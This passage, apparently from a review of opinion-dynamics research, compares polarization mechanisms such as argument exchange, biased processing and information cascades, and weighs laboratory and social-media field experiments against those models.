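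If people keep the belief they form from the first report they hear, the final division reflects where the first reports entered the network and how they spread. This can happen without homophily, but if friends tend to share an ideology, each report is likely to stay mainly on one side. An order effect distinguishes this mechanism, since a person who had heard the reports in reverse order would hold the opposite belief. The feedback loop between partner choice and belief also depends on early contacts, but its agents keep revising their beliefs as new evidence arrives.

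The other mechanism is an information cascade, in which people decide one after another and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Suppose each person has a private signal that is correct 59% of the time and flips a coin when the evidence is balanced. If the first two people choose A, the third should choose A regardless of their own signal. Everyone after that is in the same position, so later choices add no new information.

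With this signal quality, the sequence settles on the wrong answer about 38 percent of the time. A single sequence produces agreement, and Singer and colleagues point out that cascades are not enough to split a group into polarized subgroups. But two communities that cannot see each other's choices would settle on different answers about 47 percent of the time.

People in a cascade all act alike but remain unsure. After two choices of A, the third person's belief in A is 0.70 if their own signal agrees and 0.53 if it does not. Later choices add no evidence, so confidence stays at that level. Publishing the private signals could therefore quickly overturn a cascade. Members of camps formed by the loop should be much more confident and able to give several reasons.

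### Mechanisms that work together

All of these mechanisms except negative influence can operate alongside homophily. Starnini and colleagues note that biased assimilation promotes polarization particularly in networks with enough homophily. Like-minded contacts also give an agent more approval and more reasons that fit what it already remembers, and they make it more likely that the first report it receives comes from its own side. Distrust and partner selection both reduce the influence of opponents, so either can do this where the other is weak.

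Such combinations make it misleading to look for a single cause. In one of Banisch and Shamon's settings, homophily without biased processing led to a moderate consensus, and a small bias without homophily did not split the population. Together they made a split the most likely outcome. Removing only one of them would have made that one look like the sole cause. Only a comparison of all four combinations shows that the split needed both.

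| Mechanism | Does a split need homophily? | Effect of adding homophily | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop | Yes | Strengthens it | New reasons from like-minded people widen the gap, and contact with opponents narrows it |
| Negative influence | No | Weakens it | Contact with opponents widens the gap |
| Biased processing | Not if the bias is strong | Lowers the bias needed | Balanced arguments make a person more extreme without any conversation |
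| Social approval | No, but it needs cohesive groups | Strengthens it if it makes groups more cohesive | Approval without reasons strengthens conviction |
| Distrust | No | Further reduces influence between camps | People accept an opponent's evidence when they do not know its source |
| Selective forgetting | No | Probably strengthens it | Camps form although everyone hears every reason, and a written list narrows the gap |
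| Preference for belief | No | Keeps competing reports on separate sides | Reversing the order of the first reports reverses beliefs |
| Information cascade | No, but it needs separate communities | Can keep the communities separate | Choices are uniform but confidence is modest, and publishing private evidence can reverse them |

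## Testing the links in laboratory experiments

Mäs and Flache tested argument exchange against negative influence with students at the University of Groningen, by controlling who met whom and in what order.

### Passing arguments between like-minded people

Participants came in groups of eight and sat in separate cubicles. They imagined belonging to a group that had to choose a site for a new leisure center in town A, in town B or anywhere in between. Each participant marked the spot they thought best on a scale from -50 (town A) to +50 (town B). Mäs and Flache invented the towns so that nobody would arrive with arguments of their own. Each participant received three arguments, such as that a center near town A would attract students from its university. Half the group received two arguments for A and one for B, and the other half received the reverse.

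Each participant then met the seven others one at a time, by computer. Participants met three like-minded partners first and then four from the other side, as in Mäs and Flache's planning simulations, but they did not know this. In four of the groups, participants saw only their partner's current opinion. In four others, they chose one of their arguments to send and never saw opinions. In the remaining four, they exchanged both opinions and arguments.

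The table shows the average change in polarization per meeting. The measure is the same as in the simulations, but on this wider scale two camps of four at opposite ends would score about 50.

| What participants exchanged | Each like-minded meeting | Each meeting with the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | -0.21 (not significant) | -1.01 |
| Arguments only | +1.71 | -2.75 |
| Opinions and arguments | +1.91 | -2.74 |

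Polarization rose among like-minded people only when they exchanged arguments. Seeing opinions as well as arguments made no detectable difference, so the arguments seem to have caused the rise. Polarization increased by about 5 points over three meetings, or a tenth of the maximum. It fell by about 11 points over the next four meetings, so these groups ended the session less polarized than they began.

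The 96 participants belonged to just 12 groups, four per condition, and people in the same group influenced each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 96 independent participants. The 32 observations in each regression were eight measurements of each of four groups. In the first phase, the difference between the argument groups and the opinion-only groups was only just significant, with t-values of 2.01 and 2.22.

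Mäs and Flache ran 18 sessions and excluded six in which more than one participant started out leaning toward the town that fewer of their arguments supported. They based the exclusions on ratings made before the first meeting, so they did not select sessions by how much polarization rose. But losing a third of the sessions shows that people don't simply count arguments the way the model's agents do. Some participants found one argument more important than the other two together.

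The design also limited which arguments could be new. Participants could reread every argument they had received, which prevented forgetting. Everyone on a side started with the same single counterargument, as in the planning simulations, so a like-minded partner could never supply a new objection. Outside the laboratory, people who agree sometimes raise doubts that their friends have not heard.

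The experiment therefore supports the claim that new supporting arguments make people more extreme. It does not show that like-minded people mostly give each other such arguments, because the design guaranteed that they would. It also cannot show whether people prefer like-minded partners or avoid opponents more as they become more extreme, because the computer assigned every partner.

### Like-minded groups and real political issues

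People may react differently when they care about an issue and already know arguments about it. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative.

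In the working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the division between the two cities grew significantly while opinions within the groups became more alike. Averaging could explain the growing agreement within groups, but not why whole groups became more extreme. A later article by the same team, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), reports that anonymous statements of opinion also became more extreme, so participants were not just taking a tougher line in front of the others.

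These discussions were more realistic than the exchanges in Groningen but harder to interpret. Participants heard arguments, learned where others stood and received approval together, and any of these could have changed their views. The Colorado study also had no mixed groups for comparison, so it would have produced the same result if discussing a political issue with anyone makes people more extreme.

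According to Starnini and colleagues, Hobolt and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in Britain in which people recruited from a representative sample discussed immigration policy on Zoom, in either like-minded or ideologically mixed groups. Like-minded discussion made opinions more extreme and increased affective polarization, which is dislike of the other political side. Mixed discussion reduced affective polarization. The increase in dislike matters for the loop because it could lead people to avoid opponents later, but the experiment cannot show whether it does because participants did not choose their groups.

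### Looking for negative influence

In the Groningen experiment, participants became more moderate when they met the other side, the opposite of what negative influence predicts. This is weaker evidence against negative influence than it looks, because Mäs and Flache left out personal information that might have made participants hostile to each other. They also expected the two sides to start only a third of the scale apart, too close for repulsion under their threshold, though the actual gap was larger. They do not present the result as a general test of negative influence.

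The results of earlier experiments that seemed to show negative influence often had another explanation. In some, participants saw the opinions of an opposing group together with those of people on their own side, some of whom held more extreme views than the participants did. Participants who moved away from the opponents therefore also moved toward these more extreme allies.

A different problem arises in a study by Mazen and Leventhal, in which expectant mothers heard a favorable description of breastfeeding from a woman whose skin color was similar to or different from their own. A week later, mothers who had heard it from a dissimilar woman viewed breastfeeding less favorably than before. But the dissimilar speaker may not have caused this decline, because all the mothers might have become less favorable that week for other reasons, with the similar speaker offsetting the decline.

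*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two experiments designed to avoid these problems. In one, 89 sociology students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's opinion on one issue and rated their own again, repeating this seven to nine times with a new person and issue each time. Across 617 exchanges, the more the students disagreed with the other person, the further they moved toward that person's opinion. The fitted curve implies a move of about 10 points toward someone 50 points away and about 21 points toward someone at the opposite end of the scale.

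Students whose opinion exactly matched the other person's moved about 4 points away from it on average. Takács and colleagues interpret this as a slight tendency to differ from very similar people. Ordinary inconsistency between a student's two ratings could also produce this shift, since any change from a shared opinion is a move away from it. The measure also doesn't distinguish moves toward the middle of the scale from moves toward the end, so it can't show whether agreement made students more extreme.

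The other experiment tested whether people shift their opinions away from those of someone they dislike. It paired 100 students with real but anonymous partners. In about half of the 850 interactions, the researchers tried to make the partner less likeable. They told students when their partner studied a different subject, had sent an insulting message or had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other.

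After seeing the partner's opinion, students moved away from it in 8.7 percent of these interactions and 7.4 percent of the others, a difference that was not significant. However, the manipulation reduced average liking only from 60 to 57 on a 100-point scale, so the result is little evidence about people who detest each other, such as committed members of rival parties.

Negative influence might also require larger disagreements than most experiments contain. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) looks for it among Dutch Facebook users interested in politics, who were likely to hold strong opinions. In one study, 199 people read short posts arguing for or against development aid and tax deals with multinational companies. The estimates suggest that readers' opinions shifted toward a post unless it differed from their own opinion by more than about 80 percent of the scale, in which case they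 shifted away from it. The paper treats this as weak evidence for negative influence and could not distinguish the effect from chance.

In a second study, 272 people read posts written by earlier participants. Their opinions changed no more than those of people who had read nothing, so the study supports neither attraction nor repulsion.

The team then put the estimates from its first study into a simulation of 50 agents and ran it 10,000 times. The more of the population each agent could hear, the less the population polarized. Some meetings pushed agents apart, but too few to outweigh the rest. The result depends on estimates that the second study did not reproduce, but it shows that contact with opponents need not be harmful even when there is a little negative influence.

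Even without negative influence, people might ignore opinions that are too far from their own, as bounded-confidence models assume. The experiments that Starnini and colleagues review conflict on this point. Chacoma and Zanette found that people most often kept their opinion, and that whether they changed it depended on how confident both people were, not on how far apart their opinions were. In a study of attitudes to wealth redistribution, Balietti and colleagues found that people converged more with peers they felt close to.

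### Reading arguments with a bias

People also differ from the agents in Mäs and Flache's model in how they judge arguments. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* uses a survey experiment that recorded how arguments changed participants' attitudes toward six technologies for generating electricity. Banisch and Shamon had already found that a model with biased processing explained these individual changes better than earlier argument models. The later paper tests whether a similar bias could also produce the overall distribution of opinions in the survey.

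Banisch and Shamon added a source of balanced arguments from outside the population to their model. The simulated distributions closely matched the surveyed ones when the bias was moderate and the outside source influenced agents about as much as they influenced each other. The bias strength that gave the best match was compatible with the strength estimated from individual changes.

This agreement makes the model more credible, because a bias fitted only to the final distribution could have been far from the bias individuals showed. But both estimates come from the same survey, and other mechanisms might produce the same distribution. The match also depends on a steady supply of balanced information, which the standard argument-exchange model lacks. People who hear only their own side might develop quite different opinions even with the same bias.

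People's response to an argument can also depend on its wording. In the first Facebook study, the researchers wrote versions of the same argument that appealed either to fairness and the avoidance of harm, which tend to matter most to people on the left, or to loyalty, authority and purity, which matter relatively more to people on the right. The fitted model predicted that readers would move toward an argument whose wording suited their politics, however far it was from their own opinion, but they often moved away when the wording did not suit them. A week later, the wording made no clear difference, although opinions had still shifted toward the arguments.

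Part of what looks like a reaction to the other side's position may therefore be a short-lived reaction to its language. An experiment that lets opponents write their own messages cannot separate the two. The Groningen experiment avoided this problem by having participants pass on prepared arguments. Participants became more moderate after hearing the other side's arguments, so any bias they had was too weak to prevent this. Such moderation is easier to achieve on the experiment's topic, an invented leisure center, than on an issue such as immigration.

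Evidence that approval alone makes people more extreme is weaker. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* mentions that Sarközi and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this effect directly, but their results were inconclusive.

### Like-minded groups that become less divided

The results of Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) seem to contradict the Colorado study. In two online experiments, Democrats and Republicans answered factual questions that partisans tend to answer differently. They then saw estimates from members of their own party and could revise their answers. Their estimates became more accurate, and the gap between the parties narrowed, even though neither party heard from the other.

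One difference is that participants in this experiment saw numbers without reasons, while people in Colorado could explain themselves and so give each other new arguments. The opinion-only groups in Groningen were similarly limited, and like-minded meetings did not increase polarization among them either. The results are compatible if reinforcement requires reasons or evidence.

This explains why the partisan groups did not move apart, but not why they moved closer together. If all members of a party have equal influence and move toward the party's average, that average does not change, and neither does the gap between the parties. The averages can approach each other only if some people have more influence than others.

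On a factual question, discussion within each party can narrow the gap between parties, because people who are nearly right may also be more confident and revise less. Suppose the correct answer is 50, and three members of one party estimate 50, 60 and 70, while three members of the other estimate 50, 40 and 30. The averages are 60 and 40. If everyone moves halfway toward their party's average, the gap remains 20. If those who answered 50 keep their estimates and the others move halfway, both averages move toward the correct answer, to 58.3 and 41.7, and the gap shrinks to 16.7.

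Questions of policy or taste have no correct answer for both sides to move toward. The people who hold firm may be the most committed, in which case like-minded influence would move the two sides' averages apart. So whether this influence widens or narrows the gap could depend on who in the group is least willing to change.

Experiments on other groups also show that social influence does not always improve accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. Whether influence helped depended on how the initial estimates were distributed and how concentrated influence was in a few people. The same network can therefore improve estimates on one question and worsen them on another.

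Groups can also polarize when a question has a correct answer. In the model by Stein and colleagues, all agents look for the correct answer but still split under strong homophily. Stein and colleagues also cite an experiment in which influence among ideologically similar people did make beliefs less accurate, although it did not vary how much information participants could exchange.

The experiments by Becker and colleagues and the Colorado study differ in the type of question and in what participants exchanged, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more. The Groningen experiment varied what people exchanged, but only for a question without a correct answer. A direct test would use both factual and policy questions, and have some like-minded groups exchange only their positions and others exchange reasons. If the groups that exchanged reasons moved apart even on factual questions,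 exchanging reasons would matter more than the type of question.

The range of arguments people hear also matters. Colorado Politics (2026), a news site, describes organized discussions in which Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 percent. Many Republicans had worried about unpaid taxes and crime, and the discussions included evidence that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates.

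Argument exchange can explain this result, since the new information opposed what these participants already believed. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of discussing it.

*Deliberative Distortions?* distinguishes this kind of deliberation from mere discussion partly by its wide-ranging arguments and open-minded participants. It also argues that a single group discussing a single issue may or may not polarize, so only results across many groups, issues and settings are informative. By that standard, the 12 groups in Groningen, which all discussed the same leisure center, can show that reinforcement is possible but not how common it is.

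### Letting people choose their partners

None of the experiments above shows whether people who become more extreme then avoid the other side. The closest evidence is the liking scores that Takács and colleagues collected. In their first experiment, students gave an average rating of about 70 out of 100 to a stranger who shared their opinion, and the rating fell by 0.29 points for each point of disagreement. In the control interactions of the second experiment, it fell by almost the same amount, 0.28 points.

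These numbers can be roughly compared with the models. A stranger whose opinion is half the scale away would get a rating of about 55. If people chose partners in proportion to liking, they would choose a like-minded stranger 1.26 times as often as this one. The standard selection rule gives the same ratio at a homophily strength of about 0.3, far below 2, the level under which Mäs and Flache never saw a stable split.

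People may be more selective when they choose partners than their ratings suggest. Someone who always picks the most likeable of several strangers will pick the most like-minded one, even if the ratings barely differ. Disagreeing with an acquaintance about politics could also affect liking more than disagreeing with a number on a screen. Still, the comparison shows that a preference for similar people drives polarization only if it is strong or if circumstances such as a ranked feed strengthen it.

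The reinforcement observed in Groningen was also modest. If each side stayed compact, the 5-point rise in the polarization score would mean the two sides moved about 10 points further apart. At 0.29 points of liking lost per point of disagreement, that would reduce liking between them by only about 3 points. Three short conversations about an invented issue would therefore barely change whom people choose next, although years of conversation about a real issue might change it more.

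One experiment gave people some choice over whom they heard. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) had 122 people each spend ten minutes discussing a universal basic income on an imitation of the platform X. Each person interacted with 30 artificial users and no other humans. A language model had written the artificial users' posts in advance, and participants could follow or unfollow these users. The debate was either heated or moderate, and the feed either favored one side or was balanced.

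Participants followed about two accounts on average. They found the heated debates much more emotional and more polarized, but neither the tone nor the bias of the feed changed their opinions significantly. The largest average shift was 0.41 points on a five-point scale, against a basic income, when the debate was heated and 70 percent of the posts opposed a basic income.

The experiment does not test the whole loop. The artificial users never changed their opinions or wrote anything new, so participants could not influence them. Donkers and Ziegler report how many accounts participants followed, but not whether those accounts shared the participants' views or whether a change of opinion affected later choices. Ten minutes may also be too short for participants' opinions to change.

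In other experiments, people choose their sources by accuracy. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* compares its simulations with experiments on estimation tasks. In some conditions, participants were told how well others had done and could change whose answers they saw. Such feedback gives people a reason to follow someone who disagrees with them but is usually right. Political discussions rarely provide it, so people may instead judge others' reliability by whether they agree with them.

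A small change to the Groningen design would test the missing link, which is whether growing extremity reduces contact with the other side. After the three like-minded meetings, participants could see everyone's current opinion and choose their next partner. By then, groups that had exchanged arguments should be more extreme than groups that had seen only opinions. The experiment would show the link if participants who had exchanged arguments also chose opponents less often, and if this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the distance between opinions.

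## Comparing the model with field evidence

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own contacts, so field studies can measure how strongly they favor contacts who share their opinions. Some researchers have also changed what people see on social media and then surveyed their opinions. Most of this work covers American users and party politics, a narrower setting than the one in the models.

### Whom people connect with

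Connected people may hold similar opinions because circumstances brought them together or because they came to agree by talking. To isolate the effect of choosing like-minded partners, a researcher has to randomly vary the political views a stranger appears to hold.

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, tested whether people are more likely to form ties with members of their own party. They created eight Twitter accounts that looked like ordinary people and differed only in which party they supported and how strongly. The accounts followed 842 randomly assigned users who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC. Users followed back accounts from their own party nearly three times as often as accounts from the other party, a difference of about 9 percentage points. Democrats and Republicans were equally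 selective.

The accounts were strangers to the users and made contact first, so neither shared friends nor recommendations can explain the result. The size of the preference is less certain. The team had planned to follow 6,000 users, but Twitter blocked the accounts after two days, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 5 to 13.5 points. Users who retweet political news may also care more about party than most people do.

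A larger experiment tested whether users wanted content they agreed with or people who shared their politics. In *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024) used accounts that reposted similar news, but either looked human or identified themselves as bots, to follow 3,013 users. Users favored accounts from their own party over those from the other by 18 points when the accounts looked human but by only 5 when they were bots, so most of the preference was about the person rather than the content. Users also favored accounts from their own party over politically neutral ones by 8 points, and neutral ones over those from the other party by 10.

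The same paper includes rare evidence on the fourth link of the loop, in which growing distance reduces contact. In a survey, 990 people imagined that a stranger had followed them on Twitter. Those with more extreme positions on issues were less willing than others to follow back a neutral or opposing account, but about as willing to follow back one from their own party. The fourth link predicts this pattern, but the survey compared different people at one moment, so it cannot show that becoming more extreme made anyone more selective.

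People also cut ties with those who disagree with them, which was the decisive step in some of the rewiring models. In the field experiments of *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, users were more likely to block accounts from the opposing party.

In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) released automated accounts that began by following different news sources but otherwise behaved neutrally. The content these accounts later received depended strongly on the political leaning of their early connections, although the team found no strong or consistent political bias in the news feed itself.

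### How similar connected users are

Party is only a rough guide to opinion. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) scored each user's opinion from 0 to 1 and compared it with the opinions of that user's contacts. They studied two years of replies in a political forum on Reddit, replies to Italian tweets about Covid vaccination, and Twitter follower networks around six contentious American topics. They used software to score the Reddit and Italian users from their posts, and scored users in the follower networks by the political leaning of the news sites they shared.

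The team compared each user's contacts with the same number of people drawn at random. In the two reply networks, real contacts held a narrower range of opinions, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The average distance between users and their contacts was also smaller than expected by chance, but only by about 0.2 standard deviations.

A stricter comparison used random contacts drawn from a range of opinions as narrow as that of the real contacts. By chance alone, about half of users would then be closer in opinion to their real contacts than to the random ones. The share was 55 to 58 percent on Reddit and generally above 60 percent in the follower networks.

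Luan and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks partly to the strength of the ties, since people reply to opponents to argue but mostly follow accounts they like. But the follower networks also covered more divisive topics and used a different measure of opinion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of tie. Contacts could be diverse even in the follower networks. In the one on abortion, the accounts a typical user followed spanned 0.56 of the opinion scale.

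### Why these estimates do not give a value of h

None of these results can be turned into a value of h. Under the standard rule, an agent is (sᵢⱼ/sᵢₘ)ʰ times as likely to choose agent j as agent m, where s is similarity. Taking logarithms gives

h = ln(ratio of the chances) / ln(ratio of the similarities).

The Twitter experiments give the first ratio but not the second, because they recorded people's party rather than how far apart their opinions were. The table shows what a threefold preference would imply for different distances between the parties, assuming that members of the same party agree exactly.

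| Assumed beliefs of the two parties | Similarity across parties | Implied h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

These values range from well below to well above the level at which Mäs and Flache first saw a stable split. The same threefold preference is therefore compatible with a population that must reach consensus and with one that could divide.

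Estimating h properly would require the opinions of the person choosing, the person chosen and everyone else who was available. With many such choices, h would be the slope of the log chance of being chosen against log similarity. Luan and colleagues' data come closest to this, but they record only whether two users ever interacted, not how often.

The team also checked how the number of contacts changed with distance. The number tended to fall for 75 to 87 percent of users but fell at every step for only 3 to 9 percent. Users with few contacts would show irregular counts even if the standard rule were exactly right, so this doesn't refute the rule. But the irregularity prevents a reliable estimate of the slope. Errors in scoring opinions also obscure real similarity, which makes homophily look weaker than it is.

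### How common echo chambers are

The broadest data on exposure come from Facebook. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analyzed what American adults saw in their feeds in summer 2020, when 231 million people used the platform each month. Facebook's software estimated the political leaning of each user and of the friends, pages and groups whose posts they saw.

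The median user received 50.4 percent of content from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from sources with the opposite leaning. The rest came from sources without a clear leaning. These shares varied widely among users.

| Share of content from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50 to 75% | 30.6% |
| 25 to 50% | 25.6% |
| Up to 25% | 23.1% |

About half of Facebook users saw mostly like-minded sources, but only a fifth saw little else. Whether echo chambers are common therefore depends on the share of like-minded sources used to define them. The figures were almost the same for people who used Facebook every day.

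The loop depends as much on what these sources post as on who they are. A like-minded cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded content but contain no argument. Political posts made up only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, and news 6.7 percent. The loop's second link, in which like-minded people pass on supporting reasons, can operate only in this small part of the feed, unless other posts also carry political cues.

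### Changing exposure and measuring opinions on issues

If the loop is at work, people who hear more from the other side should become more moderate. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, found no sign of this. They surveyed 1,652 Americans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side.

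Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy opinions. The estimate for those who followed the account and could answer every question about its posts was 0.60 points, but it is based on 53 people. Democrats did not change significantly.

The Republicans' shift looks like negative influence, but biased processing or seeing more political content of any kind could also have produced it. Bail and colleagues could not identify the mechanism, and they note that the messages came from elites, who are more polarized than ordinary people. Such reactions do not seem typical, since *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports few of them even when the news was extreme.

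Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded messages instead of adding opposing ones. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, they moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers. Like-minded content fell to 36.2 percent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. Content from the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent.

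The team found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and positions on issues, and could rule out changes of more than 0.12 standard deviations. But as the first link predicts, treated users were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to react to posts from the other side.

Recommendations had similarly weak effects on opinions in four experiments with 8,883 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built an imitation of YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos. After each, they chose the next from four recommendations, either two from each side of the issue or three from the same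 side as the previous video and one from the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations made liberals' video choices 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' choices 12 points more conservative, but most differences in opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions, both in the third experiment, were rightward shifts on a scale from 0 to 1 of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative. A fourth experiment assigned sequences of increasingly extreme videos and did not produce substantial polarization either.

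The method could detect persuasion, because moderates' opinions did respond to whether their first video was liberal or conservative. People also had only a weak preference for content from their own side, watching it 4 to 5 points more often than if they had chosen at random, although they could not always tell a video's leaning from its thumbnail. Together with the weak preference for like-minded bots on Twitter, this suggests that people choose based more on who is speaking than on what they expect to hear.

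One recent experiment did shift opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views of the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize.

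Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People had followed conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed, and those activists' posts kept appearing after the switch. This resembles part of the loop, since what people saw changed whom they followed, and those new contacts kept similar posts in their feeds. But the average user moved to the right, whereas the loop should move each side further in its own direction.

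### Changing exposure and measuring dislike

Disliking the other side is different from disagreeing with it, and either can change without the other. The models in the preceding sections mostly represent disagreement.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much hostility 1,256 users of X, recruited in the summer of 2024, saw in their feeds. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

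Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American parties. They surveyed users the day after the experiment, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted. They did not measure opinions on issues.

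Nyhan and colleagues found no such change in dislike, although their treatment lasted much longer, probably because they selected posts by source and left most hostile posts in place. Uncivil content fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what users saw, while Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to the posts they targeted by 91 percent. The tone of political posts may therefore affect dislike more than the side they come from.

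*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month experiment in which seeing news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced dislike of the other side. The review presents this result as contrary to that of Bail and colleagues, but both can be true because the Facebook experiment measured dislike, while Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy.

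| Experiment | What changed | Length | Opinions on issues | Dislike of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Opposing messages added | 1 month | Republicans more conservative, Democrats unchanged | Not reported |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded content cut by a third | 3 months | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| Liu and colleagues | Recommendations slanted or balanced | 23 minutes | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
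| Gauthier and colleagues | Feed algorithmic or chronological | 7 weeks | Shift to the right, only when switched on | No effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1 week | Not measured | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |

### How much the weak effects count against the loop

The Facebook experiment is the hardest of these results to explain with the theory, because it changed exposure a great deal. Among the content users saw from sources with a clear leaning, the share from the other side rose from 28 to 44 percent. In Mäs and Flache's model, two moderate camps of ten agents would see about the same change if h fell from 3 to 1. If the loop operated strongly and quickly through Facebook, three months of this exposure should have made users measurably more moderate.

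A slow loop is still possible. An effect just below the 0.12 limit would reach almost half a standard deviation in a year if it accumulated at a steady rate. If the treatment was too short, its effect should grow with time, and comparing Nyhan and colleagues' November and December surveys would be a first test. Short treatment is a stronger objection to Liu and colleagues' 23-minute sessions, although they point out that much briefer messages have changed political opinions in other experiments.

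Defenders of the model can also say that the experiments did not change most conversations, and that people still talked to their families and watched television. Farrell (2024) argues in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* that ordinary search and linking could polarize beliefs even without feed algorithms, because people look for support for what they already want to believe. He bases this counterfactual on a simple model and does not present it as a description of what happened. If he is right, changing a feed does little because the sorting happens elsewhere.

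If this answer is right, effects should be larger among people who get most of their political discussion from the platform. Nyhan and colleagues found no larger effects among users who saw more political or more like-minded content, but they did not compare users by how much they discussed politics offline. They also found no sign that users turned to like-minded news outlets elsewhere to make up for the change.

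The experiments also changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends kept their usual feeds. In the models, counterarguments spread from agent to agent, so the effect of mixing builds up as more agents take part. Researchers could test this by changing the feeds of whole groups of friends. If the models are right, each person should change more when more of their contacts' feeds are changed too.

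A third defense of the model is that the experiments began after the camps had formed. If so, effects should be larger on new users and new issues. On X, starting the algorithm changed opinions but stopping it did not, which is consistent with this explanation. On Facebook, however, the effect did not vary with how long ago people had joined.

This last defense also limits what the theory can explain. In the argument-exchange model, two camps that start talking again eventually merge, even after a complete split. To explain why existing camps would not respond to more contact, defenders have to add another mechanism, such as biased processing or distrust of opponents. Partner selection might then have created the camps, but it would not be the main reason they last.

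### Fitting models to opinion data

Researchers can also compare models by how well they reproduce the opinions people report, without changing anyone's exposure. They simulate a model with many parameter settings and keep the settings that produce a final distribution of opinions closest to a survey's. Applied to the survey on electricity technologies, this method supported biased processing, but other mechanisms can often match a distribution equally well.

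Banisch and Wessels' equation for biased processing illustrates the problem. Suppose two equal camps hold opinions of +o and −o, and a share c of meetings cross between them. The camps stay where they are when the pull toward the center equals the push outward:

2co = tanh(2βo)[1 − (1 − 2c)o²],

where β is again the strength of the bias. Solving this for camps at ±0.89 gives a different bias for each level of contact.

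| Meetings that cross between camps | Bias needed for camps at ±0.89 |
|---|---|
| 50% (random choice) | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.30 |

A survey would show the same two peaks in each case, so researchers could not use it to distinguish strong bias from weaker bias combined with homophily. The difference matters for reducing polarization. If people in the last population began to meet at random, the camps would merge, because a bias below 0.5 cannot sustain a split without homophily. This change would not help the first population, whose members already meet at random and remain divided.

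Data on contacts would help separate these cases, and so would repeated surveys of the same people. A single survey cannot distinguish a population whose members rarely change their minds from one whose members often do. Suppose 40 percent of a population is against a policy, 20 percent neutral and 40 percent in favor. These shares stay constant if 1 percent of each camp becomes neutral every month while 2 percent of neutral people join each camp. They also stay constant if all these rates are ten times higher.

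A survey's response scale can also distort the comparison. Starnini and colleagues point out that many people treat 5 as the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10, although the true midpoint is 5.5. This produces a peak at 5 that has nothing to do with social influence. A modeler should therefore simulate how agents would answer the survey, including this habit, before comparing the distributions.

Following people over time can also reveal that a model has one rule right and another wrong. Reddit users' contacts hold opinions closer to their own than chance would produce, as bounded-confidence models assume. But Luan and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of how the same users' opinions changed gave only limited support to the models' other assumption, that people move toward the average opinion of those contacts.

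## Replacing the rules with language-model agents

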